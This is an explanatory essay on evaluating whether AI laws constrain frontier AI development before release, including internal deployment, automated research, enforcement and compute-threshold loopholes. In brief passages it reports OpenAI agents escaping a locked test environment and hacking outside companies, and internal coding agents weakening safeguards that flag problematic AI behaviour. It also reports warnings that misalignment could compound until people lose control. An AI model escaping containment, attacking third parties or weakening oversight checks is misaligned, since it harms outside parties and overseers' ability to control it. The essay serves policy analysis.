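# How to judge whether an AI law constrains the most dangerous kinds of AI development

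## The stages of frontier AI development and the paths thought most dangerous

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, build these models and sell access to some of them. Governments have begun to regulate this work, but their laws start to apply at different stages. Some apply when a company trains a model or when its own staff start using it. Many more apply only once a customer can buy the model or somebody uses it to make a decision about another person. Much of what worries researchers happens earlier, inside the company, so the stage at which a law applies largely determines whether it covers the development they consider most dangerous.

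### From training to use

Developers first train a model in two stages. In pretraining, a company runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants through this second stage. Lawmakers usually single out frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

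The training run is one part of a longer process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research nonprofit Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. AI systems have taken over some of these phases much faster than others.

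Companies test a model during and after training to learn what it can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and whether it behaves as they intended. Testing also carries risks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

A company can start using a model internally as soon as the model works. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a system is past development, since it already does useful work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that a company may also keep a model internal for its whole life.

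External deployment means making the model available to customers or the public through an app, a paid connection to the company's servers, or published weights. Others can then build on it. For example, a bank may build the model into loan software, or a developer, sometimes the one that made the original, may train a smaller model on its outputs, a process called distillation. In practice the stages overlap, because a company can keep retraining a model that its staff already use.

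### Ever more capable general models

The most familiar worry is about capability. Training a general model produces many abilities at once, some of which the company discovers only by testing, and a model that is good at writing software is also good at breaking into it. In August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined by the company's own safety framework. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. A rule that restrains one model can therefore leave a company's overall effort about as large as before.

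Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. Around that time, reasoning models arrived and the leading companies put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Doubts about this path usually concern what such scores measure. Benchmarks are full of well-specified tasks because a computer can grade them, and progress on these tasks may be faster than progress on the messy work that fills most jobs. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates models for the leading companies, attached this caveat to its own finding of rapid progress at Anthropic.

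### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI systems. People fear a loop in which each model takes over more of the research and helps produce a better model sooner, with fewer people involved each time. Researchers call the full cycle recursive self-improvement. Pistillo, summarising the literature, describes a concern that capabilities could explode, and that people could then lose the ability to understand, audit or control the resulting technology.

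In a June 2026 report summarised by The Decoder, Anthropic warned that rare cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intended, could compound in such a loop until people lost control of the systems. Progress stalls in one of the report's three scenarios. Kaplan thinks companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. It argues for continuing on the grounds that an automated researcher could also do safety research and build defences against dangerous AI.

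Both companies have published figures on their progress. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it fully autonomously. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 task types. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the grade. Claude therefore graded its own contribution, which is a reason to treat 26% as a rough figure. The rise over six months is harder to dismiss,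 since a grader that overrated Claude in August would presumably have overrated it in February as well.

OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises a second OpenAI report, from November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over, rather than to the model's abilities. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide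 whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

METR has come closest to an outside check. Anthropic gave it about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the explanation and guessed that AI's help with the research was the main cause. If that guess is right, a law based only on the amount of training computation will miss much of what now drives progress. But the evidence is hard for anyone else to examine. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

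Some researchers doubt that faster coding speeds up overall progress nearly as much. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that non-coding work limits the overall gain, though some colleagues disagree. For example, if a researcher spends half their time thinking, attending meetings and waiting for experiments, and nothing can replace those hours, even instantaneous coding would only double their output.

Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement far lower, at about a fivefold speed-up of labour, so a real fourfold gain would be grounds for expecting powerful AI much sooner. The essay calls for credible measurements of the gain, which are scarce. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged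 that the company's staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly.

### Internal deployment with fewer safeguards

Automated research takes place inside the company, where conditions add to the danger. Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, without the refusals and content filters that customers encounter. An internal system may also have permission to read proprietary code, change experimental code and launch training runs. An employee could use it to cause harm deliberately, or cause harm by accident with a badly written prompt. If the system can launch training runs, its mistakes can also carry over into later models. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice these problems, because there are no customers to complain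 and no independent researchers testing the system.

There is some evidence for these worries. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

There is a reasonable case that internal use is safer than public release, because a company controls its own environment, knows who its users are, and can watch its agents closely. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. The screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions. The block rate does not measure how many harmful actions got through.

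### Loss or release of model weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A thief might take the weights from the company's servers, or the company might publish them. Either way, nobody can recall the copies. Thieves can also take a model that its developer never meant to release, and a law that applies only once a model is released does nothing about that danger.

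Deliberate release, unlike theft, has many defenders. Willison (2026) describes a July 2026 open letter that placed open models in a long tradition of building on existing technology, which it said had driven innovation since the rise of open-source software. Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published its own position, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of models "misused to carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks" and of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States. He added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

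### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement warning of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the text). More than 1,200 people had signed by an early count (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The total later passed 1,300 and included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*).

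The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause, and The Decoder points out that they disagree with one another. Their signatures are good evidence of what insiders fear but weaker evidence of how near the danger is. Insiders may also benefit from rules that hold back their rivals.

The statement's most useful point for lawmakers is that competition puts each company and each country under pressure not to slow down alone. A law that binds every developer at once could relieve some of that pressure within one country. Since the statement, members of Congress have introduced bills on self-improving AI.

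### A law on uses and a law on development

Many AI laws do not address frontier development. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence consequential decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and insurance. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A lender that used one to turn down an applicant had to explain the decision and offer a way to appeal. Developers also had to give their customers summaries of the data used to train a high-risk system. These duties were strict, but the Act set no limit on how capable a model a company could train, or on how the company used it in its own research.

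Kwon and Casper attribute this kind of gap to three assumptions that AI law has inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that harm comes from use outside the company, and that duties start when a product enters the market. Other dangerous industries are regulated differently. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

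Two invented companies illustrate the difference. Company A is a US developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. It trains a model using 4 × 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), four times the usual US threshold for a frontier model. For nine months, only A's staff can use the model, and they use it to automate AI research. Then A distils it into a small model and sells that. Company B, also American, has no revenue and $5 billion from investors. It trains the same kind of model, uses it internally and never releases anything.

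The 2024 Colorado Act would not have covered A's nine months of automated research. It would have applied later, if a bank used the small model to help decide on loans. B would have been almost entirely outside the Act. If B had used its model to screen job applicants in Colorado, the Act could have covered the screening, but it would have imposed no duties on B's use of the same model to develop its successor.

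## Eight questions to ask of a statute

Colorado's 2024 Act did not cover Company A's nine months of automated research because its duties applied only to AI used in decisions about people. Newer statutes are harder to judge because some explicitly mention frontier models and internal use but still let Company A carry on as before. Eight questions help determine whether a law binds a developer before it releases a model.

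| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** at which stage does the first duty begin? | Before a large training run, with a further duty when staff start using the model | At sale or public release |
| **Coverage:** can a dangerous developer sit outside? | The law applies to anyone who trains a sufficiently powerful model | A revenue or location test leaves some developers out |
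| **Substance:** does the law forbid conduct or set a sufficiency standard? | The developer must keep risk below a stated level or stop | The developer must describe what it does |
| **Exemptions:** do carve-outs swallow the rule? | Carve-outs are few and depend on what a system does | A developer can exempt itself by calling its work research |
| **Definitions:** who decides what vague terms mean? | The statute or a regulator | The developer |
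| **Visibility:** can the regulator learn of a breach without the developer's own report? | Yes, through registration, inspection and protected whistleblowers | No, it has only the company's summaries |
| **Enforcement:** can the regulator stop the activity and make a breach unprofitable? | It can order a halt, impose a penalty larger than the gain, and has expert staff | It can seek a small fine afterwards |
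| **Durability:** can pre-emption, amendment or relocation undo the law? | Only with difficulty | Easily |

### Trigger, coverage and substance

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed duties "before beginning to initially train a covered model", including building the means to shut the model down, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, suggesting that governments make access to the newest AI chips conditional on oversight, so that a developer outside the scheme could not train a risky model. By contrast, if a law's duties begin only when somebody outside the company gets the model, they start nine months late for A and never start for B.

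An early trigger is not enough by itself, because a model can become more useful after training. A company can often get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing laws and policies that use compute thresholds. All of them attach duties to the computation used in training, and none to inference, the computation used to run a finished model. A law that covers only training would not account for these later gains, so the strongest answer includes a second duty that applies when the company uses the model internally.

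B is the hard case for coverage. *More on SB 53* points out that California's SB 53 counts a company as a large frontier developer only if its revenue, from any source, passed $500 million in the previous year. B has no revenue, so it would not qualify. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also mentions a worry that some developers will stay just below the computation or revenue threshold to avoid the law.

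A gap in coverage also makes the law less useful for the companies it covers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In its model, if one lab slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than if the rule bound all three.

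Substance depends mostly on whether the law requires safety measures to be good enough or only to exist on paper. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 would let a company announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk. A company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing a new policy.

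A law can also require care without limiting speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on pace. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. The model's three labs finish the race in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Forcing every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while the common rule lowers it to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the exact results deserve little weight. The distinction between care and pace still holds, and a reader should check which of them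 a statute regulates.

### Exemptions, definitions and visibility

The details of a law can make it much weaker, even if it begins early, covers everyone and sets a real standard. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper looked for such weaknesses in how four frameworks treat internal deployment: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps, each present in some form in all four.

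One gap is unclear scope. The EU Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this should not cover a company that uses AI to speed up work on a commercial model, as A does, but the exemption's boundaries are untested. In California and New York, large developers must review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither statute defines "extensively", so three months in, A could argue that it was still experimenting.

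Compliance checks at fixed times leave another gap, because AI systems keep changing between them. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March it may be a substantially different system. But if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company has nothing to disclose until the next scheduled report. The EU code is more responsive because it requires a new assessment after a material change in capability, but the developer still judges what is material.

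Missing definitions cause similar trouble for accident reporting. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the duty to report depends on the term "serious incident", which the Act defines for complete AI systems but not for the models inside them.

The last gap is the regulator's lack of information. A regulator usually establishes that a company falls under a law first and then demands documents. With a purely internal model, the regulator would need the documents to establish that the law applies. The proposed federal act would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know whom to ask. B could run its model for years unnoticed unless an employee spoke up. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, which gives the regulator a list of companies but not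 of the models they use internally.

The remedies also have drawbacks. A law could begin to apply when a company relies on a system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Those criteria match the danger well, but the regulator would depend on the company to report meeting them. A limit on the total computation used to run an internal model would be easier to check but might be a poor measure of the danger.

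Some exemptions do little harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. This matters little while universities cannot afford frontier training runs. An exemption for companies with low revenue does much more harm, because B would qualify.

### When companies write their own rules

Many AI laws require a developer to write a safety plan but leave most of its content to the developer. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from two others. A government can prescribe a technology, such as a particular filter, or a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Under management-based regulation, it requires companies to study their own risks and plan for them.

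They think this approach makes most sense when results are hard to measure and companies differ from one another or change quickly. Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that AI meets both conditions, because regulators know less than developers do, the technology has too many uses for one set of rules, and a fixed standard may soon be out of date. They would require companies to plan, test and monitor their systems, with outside audits where necessary.

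This argument applies only partly to frontier AI development. The technology does change quickly, and nobody can measure a rare catastrophe in advance. But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could realistically read every developer's plan before training began. By contrast, one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a US rule on chemical accidents, covered more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for officials to approve every plan beforehand.

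The harder problem is incentives. A company will plan voluntarily if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company with a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million, so that planning has an expected value of $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that it will find a problem the government will force it to fix for $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company would rather not look. An AI developer has the same reason to avoid a test that might force it to stop using its best model. The regulator therefore has to be able to judge the quality of the planning as well as whether the company follows its plan.

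Experience with food safety shows how difficult that is. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify hazards and control them. The department had inspectors at every plant, but when it examined 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, 44 had significant violations, 42 of them because their hazard analysis was incomplete. Even so, salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60% depending on the product, and illness from the seven main foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not rule out other causes.

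Later research that Coglianese and Crum cite also found reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. So self-written rules can do some good even when compliance is poor. But a modest average improvement is less reassuring when the concern is a single catastrophe. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged that the benefits were unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the main form of environmental protection.

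### Whether the penalty exceeds the gain

Coglianese and Lazer's model has a blunt implication for enforcement. Self-written rules work only if the government can sufficiently raise the chance of catching a breach or the consequences of one. In its simplest form, breaking the law pays when

chance of detection × fine < gain from the delay avoided.

Suppose A could comply only by delaying its internal research for a month, and that the delay would cost it $200 million, or 1% of its annual revenue. A $1 million fine would not deter A even if detection were certain, because complying would cost 200 times as much.

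A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $60 million and the breach is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection passes one in three. If compliance took three months at the same monthly cost, A would break even on the breach only if it were certain to be caught. 3% of B's turnover is nothing, so a law that sets fines as a percentage of turnover also needs a fixed minimum fine.

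SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million applies to each violation, so fines can add up. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that the statute does not define exactly what counts as one violation. If each day of A's nine months counted as a separate violation, the maximum would total about $270 million, enough to deter a one-month gain if the chance of detection were about three in four. The same article says a court is unlikely to accept daily counting.

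The assumed $200 million may well be too low. Gan's model reproduces labs that put half their computing power into research only if the contest for commercial leadership supplies about nine-tenths of the incentive for speed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes a similar point: a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. It also cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A law that delayed every company equally would cost less to obey, since none would fall behind its rivals, but a company that cheated alone would still gain on the others.

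Companies also care about their reputations, and many managers obey the law without doing this calculation. Still, an order to stop is a better tool than a fine, because it takes away the gain, while a company that pays a fine can keep it. But an order depends on somebody noticing the breach in time, and on expertise. Officials in the two largest meat inspection offices said that, with the staff they had, they might need five more years to review every plant's safety plan.

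### Whether the law lasts

A federal law can override a state law even if no court has found fault with it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and March 2026 White House recommendations for a federal law that would displace many of them. Legislators can also remove provisions before a bill passes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both required outside evaluation at some point, but neither does now.

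Relocating to avoid a law is easier for some companies than for others. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Company A could train its model elsewhere, but the act would apply again if it sold a frontier model to New Yorkers. Company B has no customers, so it could avoid the act by moving all its work out of the state.

A permanent statute can become outdated as the technology it describes changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that Congress could take years to update a federal law, and wants an agency to have the power to adjust which models and developers the law covers.

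### Why the answers should not be added up

Adding up marks for each answer would be misleading, because good answers elsewhere cannot make up for a failure on trigger, coverage or substance. If a law applies only from the point of sale, even excellent inspectors and enormous fines do nothing about A's nine months of internal research. If it leaves out companies without revenue, it does not constrain B. If it requires only a description, a company can describe a dangerous practice accurately and continue it. Any one of these failures makes the law ineffective against that path to danger, though it may still work against another, such as theft of model weights, and a second law may fill the gap.

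The other five questions are more often matters of degree. Poor visibility, for instance, lowers the chance of detection, but a larger budget or a new regulation may improve visibility. A very broad exemption, however, amounts to a failure of coverage.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* grades SB 53 on ten principles with a four-level rubric. Transparency, security and cooperation rate 2, or "partial". Safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design rate 1, or "vague". Data stewardship and explainability rate 0, or "absent". The paper is a useful survey of what the law omits, and it correctly notes that the law has no ban on deploying a dangerous model. But it lists the principles without ranking them. If California added strict rules on the origin of training data and on explaining a model's outputs,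 both zero scores would rise, and A could carry on exactly as before.

Averaging makes the problem worse. A companion essay, Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), scores SB 53 on four principles and reports a mean of 1.75 out of 5. Readers can't tell from that mean whether the law covers training or internal use.

An earlier method from the same project added up scores weighted 40% for obligations, 30% for enforcement, 20% for matching the project's definitions and 10% for keywords. A law with no marks for enforcement and full marks for everything else would get 3.5 out of 5, which rounds up to 4. The formula does cap the score at 1 when a law contains no obligations, so its designer accepted that some gaps should override a law's other strengths. In Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 applied the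 method to a draft of SB 53 that still required outside audits and gave it 5 out of 5 for safety.

### Laws that inform without binding

Even a law that stops nobody may be worth having, because it produces evidence that later laws can use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, favoured policies that generate evidence, including evidence about internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that regular, detailed reports may be one of the few ways to make sure someone identifies and manages the risks of internal models in time. Disclosure can also change developers' behaviour directly if customers leave or investors object.

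This is a reason to pass such laws. The eight questions do not count against it, because they measure only constraint and a law can provide other things. But the evidence is only as good as the visibility the law provides. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, regulators get summaries of internal risk assessments but not the underlying test data. Those summaries are confidential, so customers and investors cannot react to them, and B has no customers anyway. Evidence also helps only if somebody can act on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it had found in a model already on the market.

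### What would show that a law had worked

The clearest sign that a law constrains a company would be a change in what the company does before release. The company might postpone a training run until it had met a safety standard, or keep a finished model away from its research staff for longer. It might stop letting an internal model launch training runs, or restore refusals it had removed for employees. A longer safety document would be much weaker evidence, and so would a later public release, since the company might be using the model internally the whole time.

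Evaluators would then have to show that the law caused the change. OpenAI tightened security around Astra under its own safety framework, so a company that did the same after a new statute might have done it anyway. It was similarly hard to judge the effect of a Massachusetts law that required companies to plan to use fewer toxic chemicals. Toxic emissions in the state fell faster than the national average, but so did emissions in many other New England states that had no comparable law.

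A fair test would compare developers just above a legal threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after the law took effect. Researchers would need to count each company's total research computation, since a company can shift computing power between models, as OpenAI did. They should also check whether companies moved below the threshold or out of the state. Such moves would show that the law had changed behaviour, but the dangerous work might be continuing where the law did not apply.

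## Thresholds that decide which developers are covered

Comparing developers just above and just below a legal threshold requires knowing what the threshold measures. Frontier AI laws usually measure training computation. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and Illinois, and 10^25 in the European Union. The three states also reserve most of their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Company A exceeds both thresholds, while Company B exceeds only the computation threshold. Other developers may be able to build similar models without exceeding either.

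### Estimating training computation

Analysts usually estimate the computation in pretraining with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters are counted. Reinforcement learning adds further operations to the total.

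For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | EU line (10^25) | US state line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model just under the US line | 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Company A's large model | 1 trillion | 67 trillion | about 4 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
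| Company A's small distilled model | 20 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

Another 2 trillion tokens would take the first model over the US line, although 5% more data would hardly change what it can do.

Outsiders often have to guess at these inputs. Epoch AI uses parameter counts and dataset sizes where companies publish them, and otherwise works from the hardware and the length of the run, or from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even records it labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three. With that margin, the true figure behind an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 3.2 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^26, so a regulator could not use the estimate to decide a close case.

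### Ways to stay below the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a developer can gain capability without crossing a compute threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse an existing model to train a new one, expand a model, or use more computation each time a model runs.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset. It becomes a loophole if a law counts only the computation used in the original run. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, fine-tune it with another 4 × 10^25, and never exceed 10^26 in a single run. Since ordinary fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% of the computation of the original training, Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it exceeds 15%. They base this figure on published data on how a model's prediction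 error falls as computation grows. Chance variation in the error is about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement to be confident that it is real, which takes 14.4% more computation.

The 15% rule may be too lenient. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original computation. They also assume that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, which was a safer assumption before companies put so much effort into reinforcement learning.

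Distillation is the best-known way to reuse a model. A distilled model can be up to about ten times smaller than its teacher, and in one experiment the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation. A related method, kickstarting, uses trained agents to teach a new one. In one study, the new agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the training steps and ended up performing 42% better.

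Pistillo and Villalobos describe a plan like Company A's, in which a developer trains a large "incognito" model, never launches it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. They suggest two remedies. A law could cover every model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, which would include A's small model. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. At 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, A's small model would be over a reduced EU threshold of 10^24 but under a reduced US threshold of 10^25. The loophole concerns only the model A eventually sells, since the large model A uses for internal research is over the ordinary threshold from the start.

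Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model, so that developers do not have to train the larger model from scratch. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20% to 76%. If expansion saved half, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would normally take 1.8 × 10^26.

The last method, which needs no extra training, is to let a model use 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each request. This can make up for roughly 100 times less training computation, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^26. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where they continue much further. Pistillo and Villalobos think the added cost per request may deter companies that serve the public. That cost is probably less of an obstacle for a company whose only users are its own researchers.

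All these multiples are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the experiments behind them were not designed to measure savings in computation, and several used models far smaller than today's frontier models.

### What counts towards the total

State laws have dealt with the simplest of these loopholes. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, and SB 315, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, have the same rule. Under this rule, the 9.6 × 10^25 model becomes a frontier model if its developer's later training adds more than about 4% to that total.

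The EU also uses a cumulative total of training compute. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generates. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data.

| Law | Later fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Distillation from a model over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
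| California, New York (as amended) and Illinois | Yes | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably, as a way to improve the model before deployment | Yes | No mention |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | Unclear | Unclear | No mention | No mention |

The rule on synthetic data could determine whether A's small model exceeds the EU threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If A's trillion-parameter model wrote all 20 trillion tokens of training data, generating them would take 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold. The small model would stay under the threshold only if the larger model wrote less than about 19% of the data. It is uncertain whether regulators would calculate the total this way, since Pistillo and Villalobos read the Act as not addressing reuse. In the three US states, the small model's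 total would probably remain 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model. An amendment removed that provision, along with a requirement that the frontier model cost more than $100 million in computation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers can still get around all of these thresholds by using more computation on each request.

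### How many models are over the lines

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that might qualify. The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. xAI's Grok-3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though the Claude estimate is much more speculative. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

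Published statements about the higher threshold conflict, partly because they were made at different times. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that no known model exceeded 10^26, which was correct for the data they had checked in December 2024, before Grok-3 came out in February 2025. Brookings made the same claim after California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and put the threshold several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI's estimates contradict this. Brookings also says that the law covers about five to eight companies, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no known model exceeds the threshold, since the law covers only companies that have trained or started training such a model. By July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number of models above the threshold at "only a handful".

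The number may grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. It counts only models that companies have made public, so A's large model would be missing for nine months and B's would never appear. Even for public models, training compute can be hard to determine. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run.

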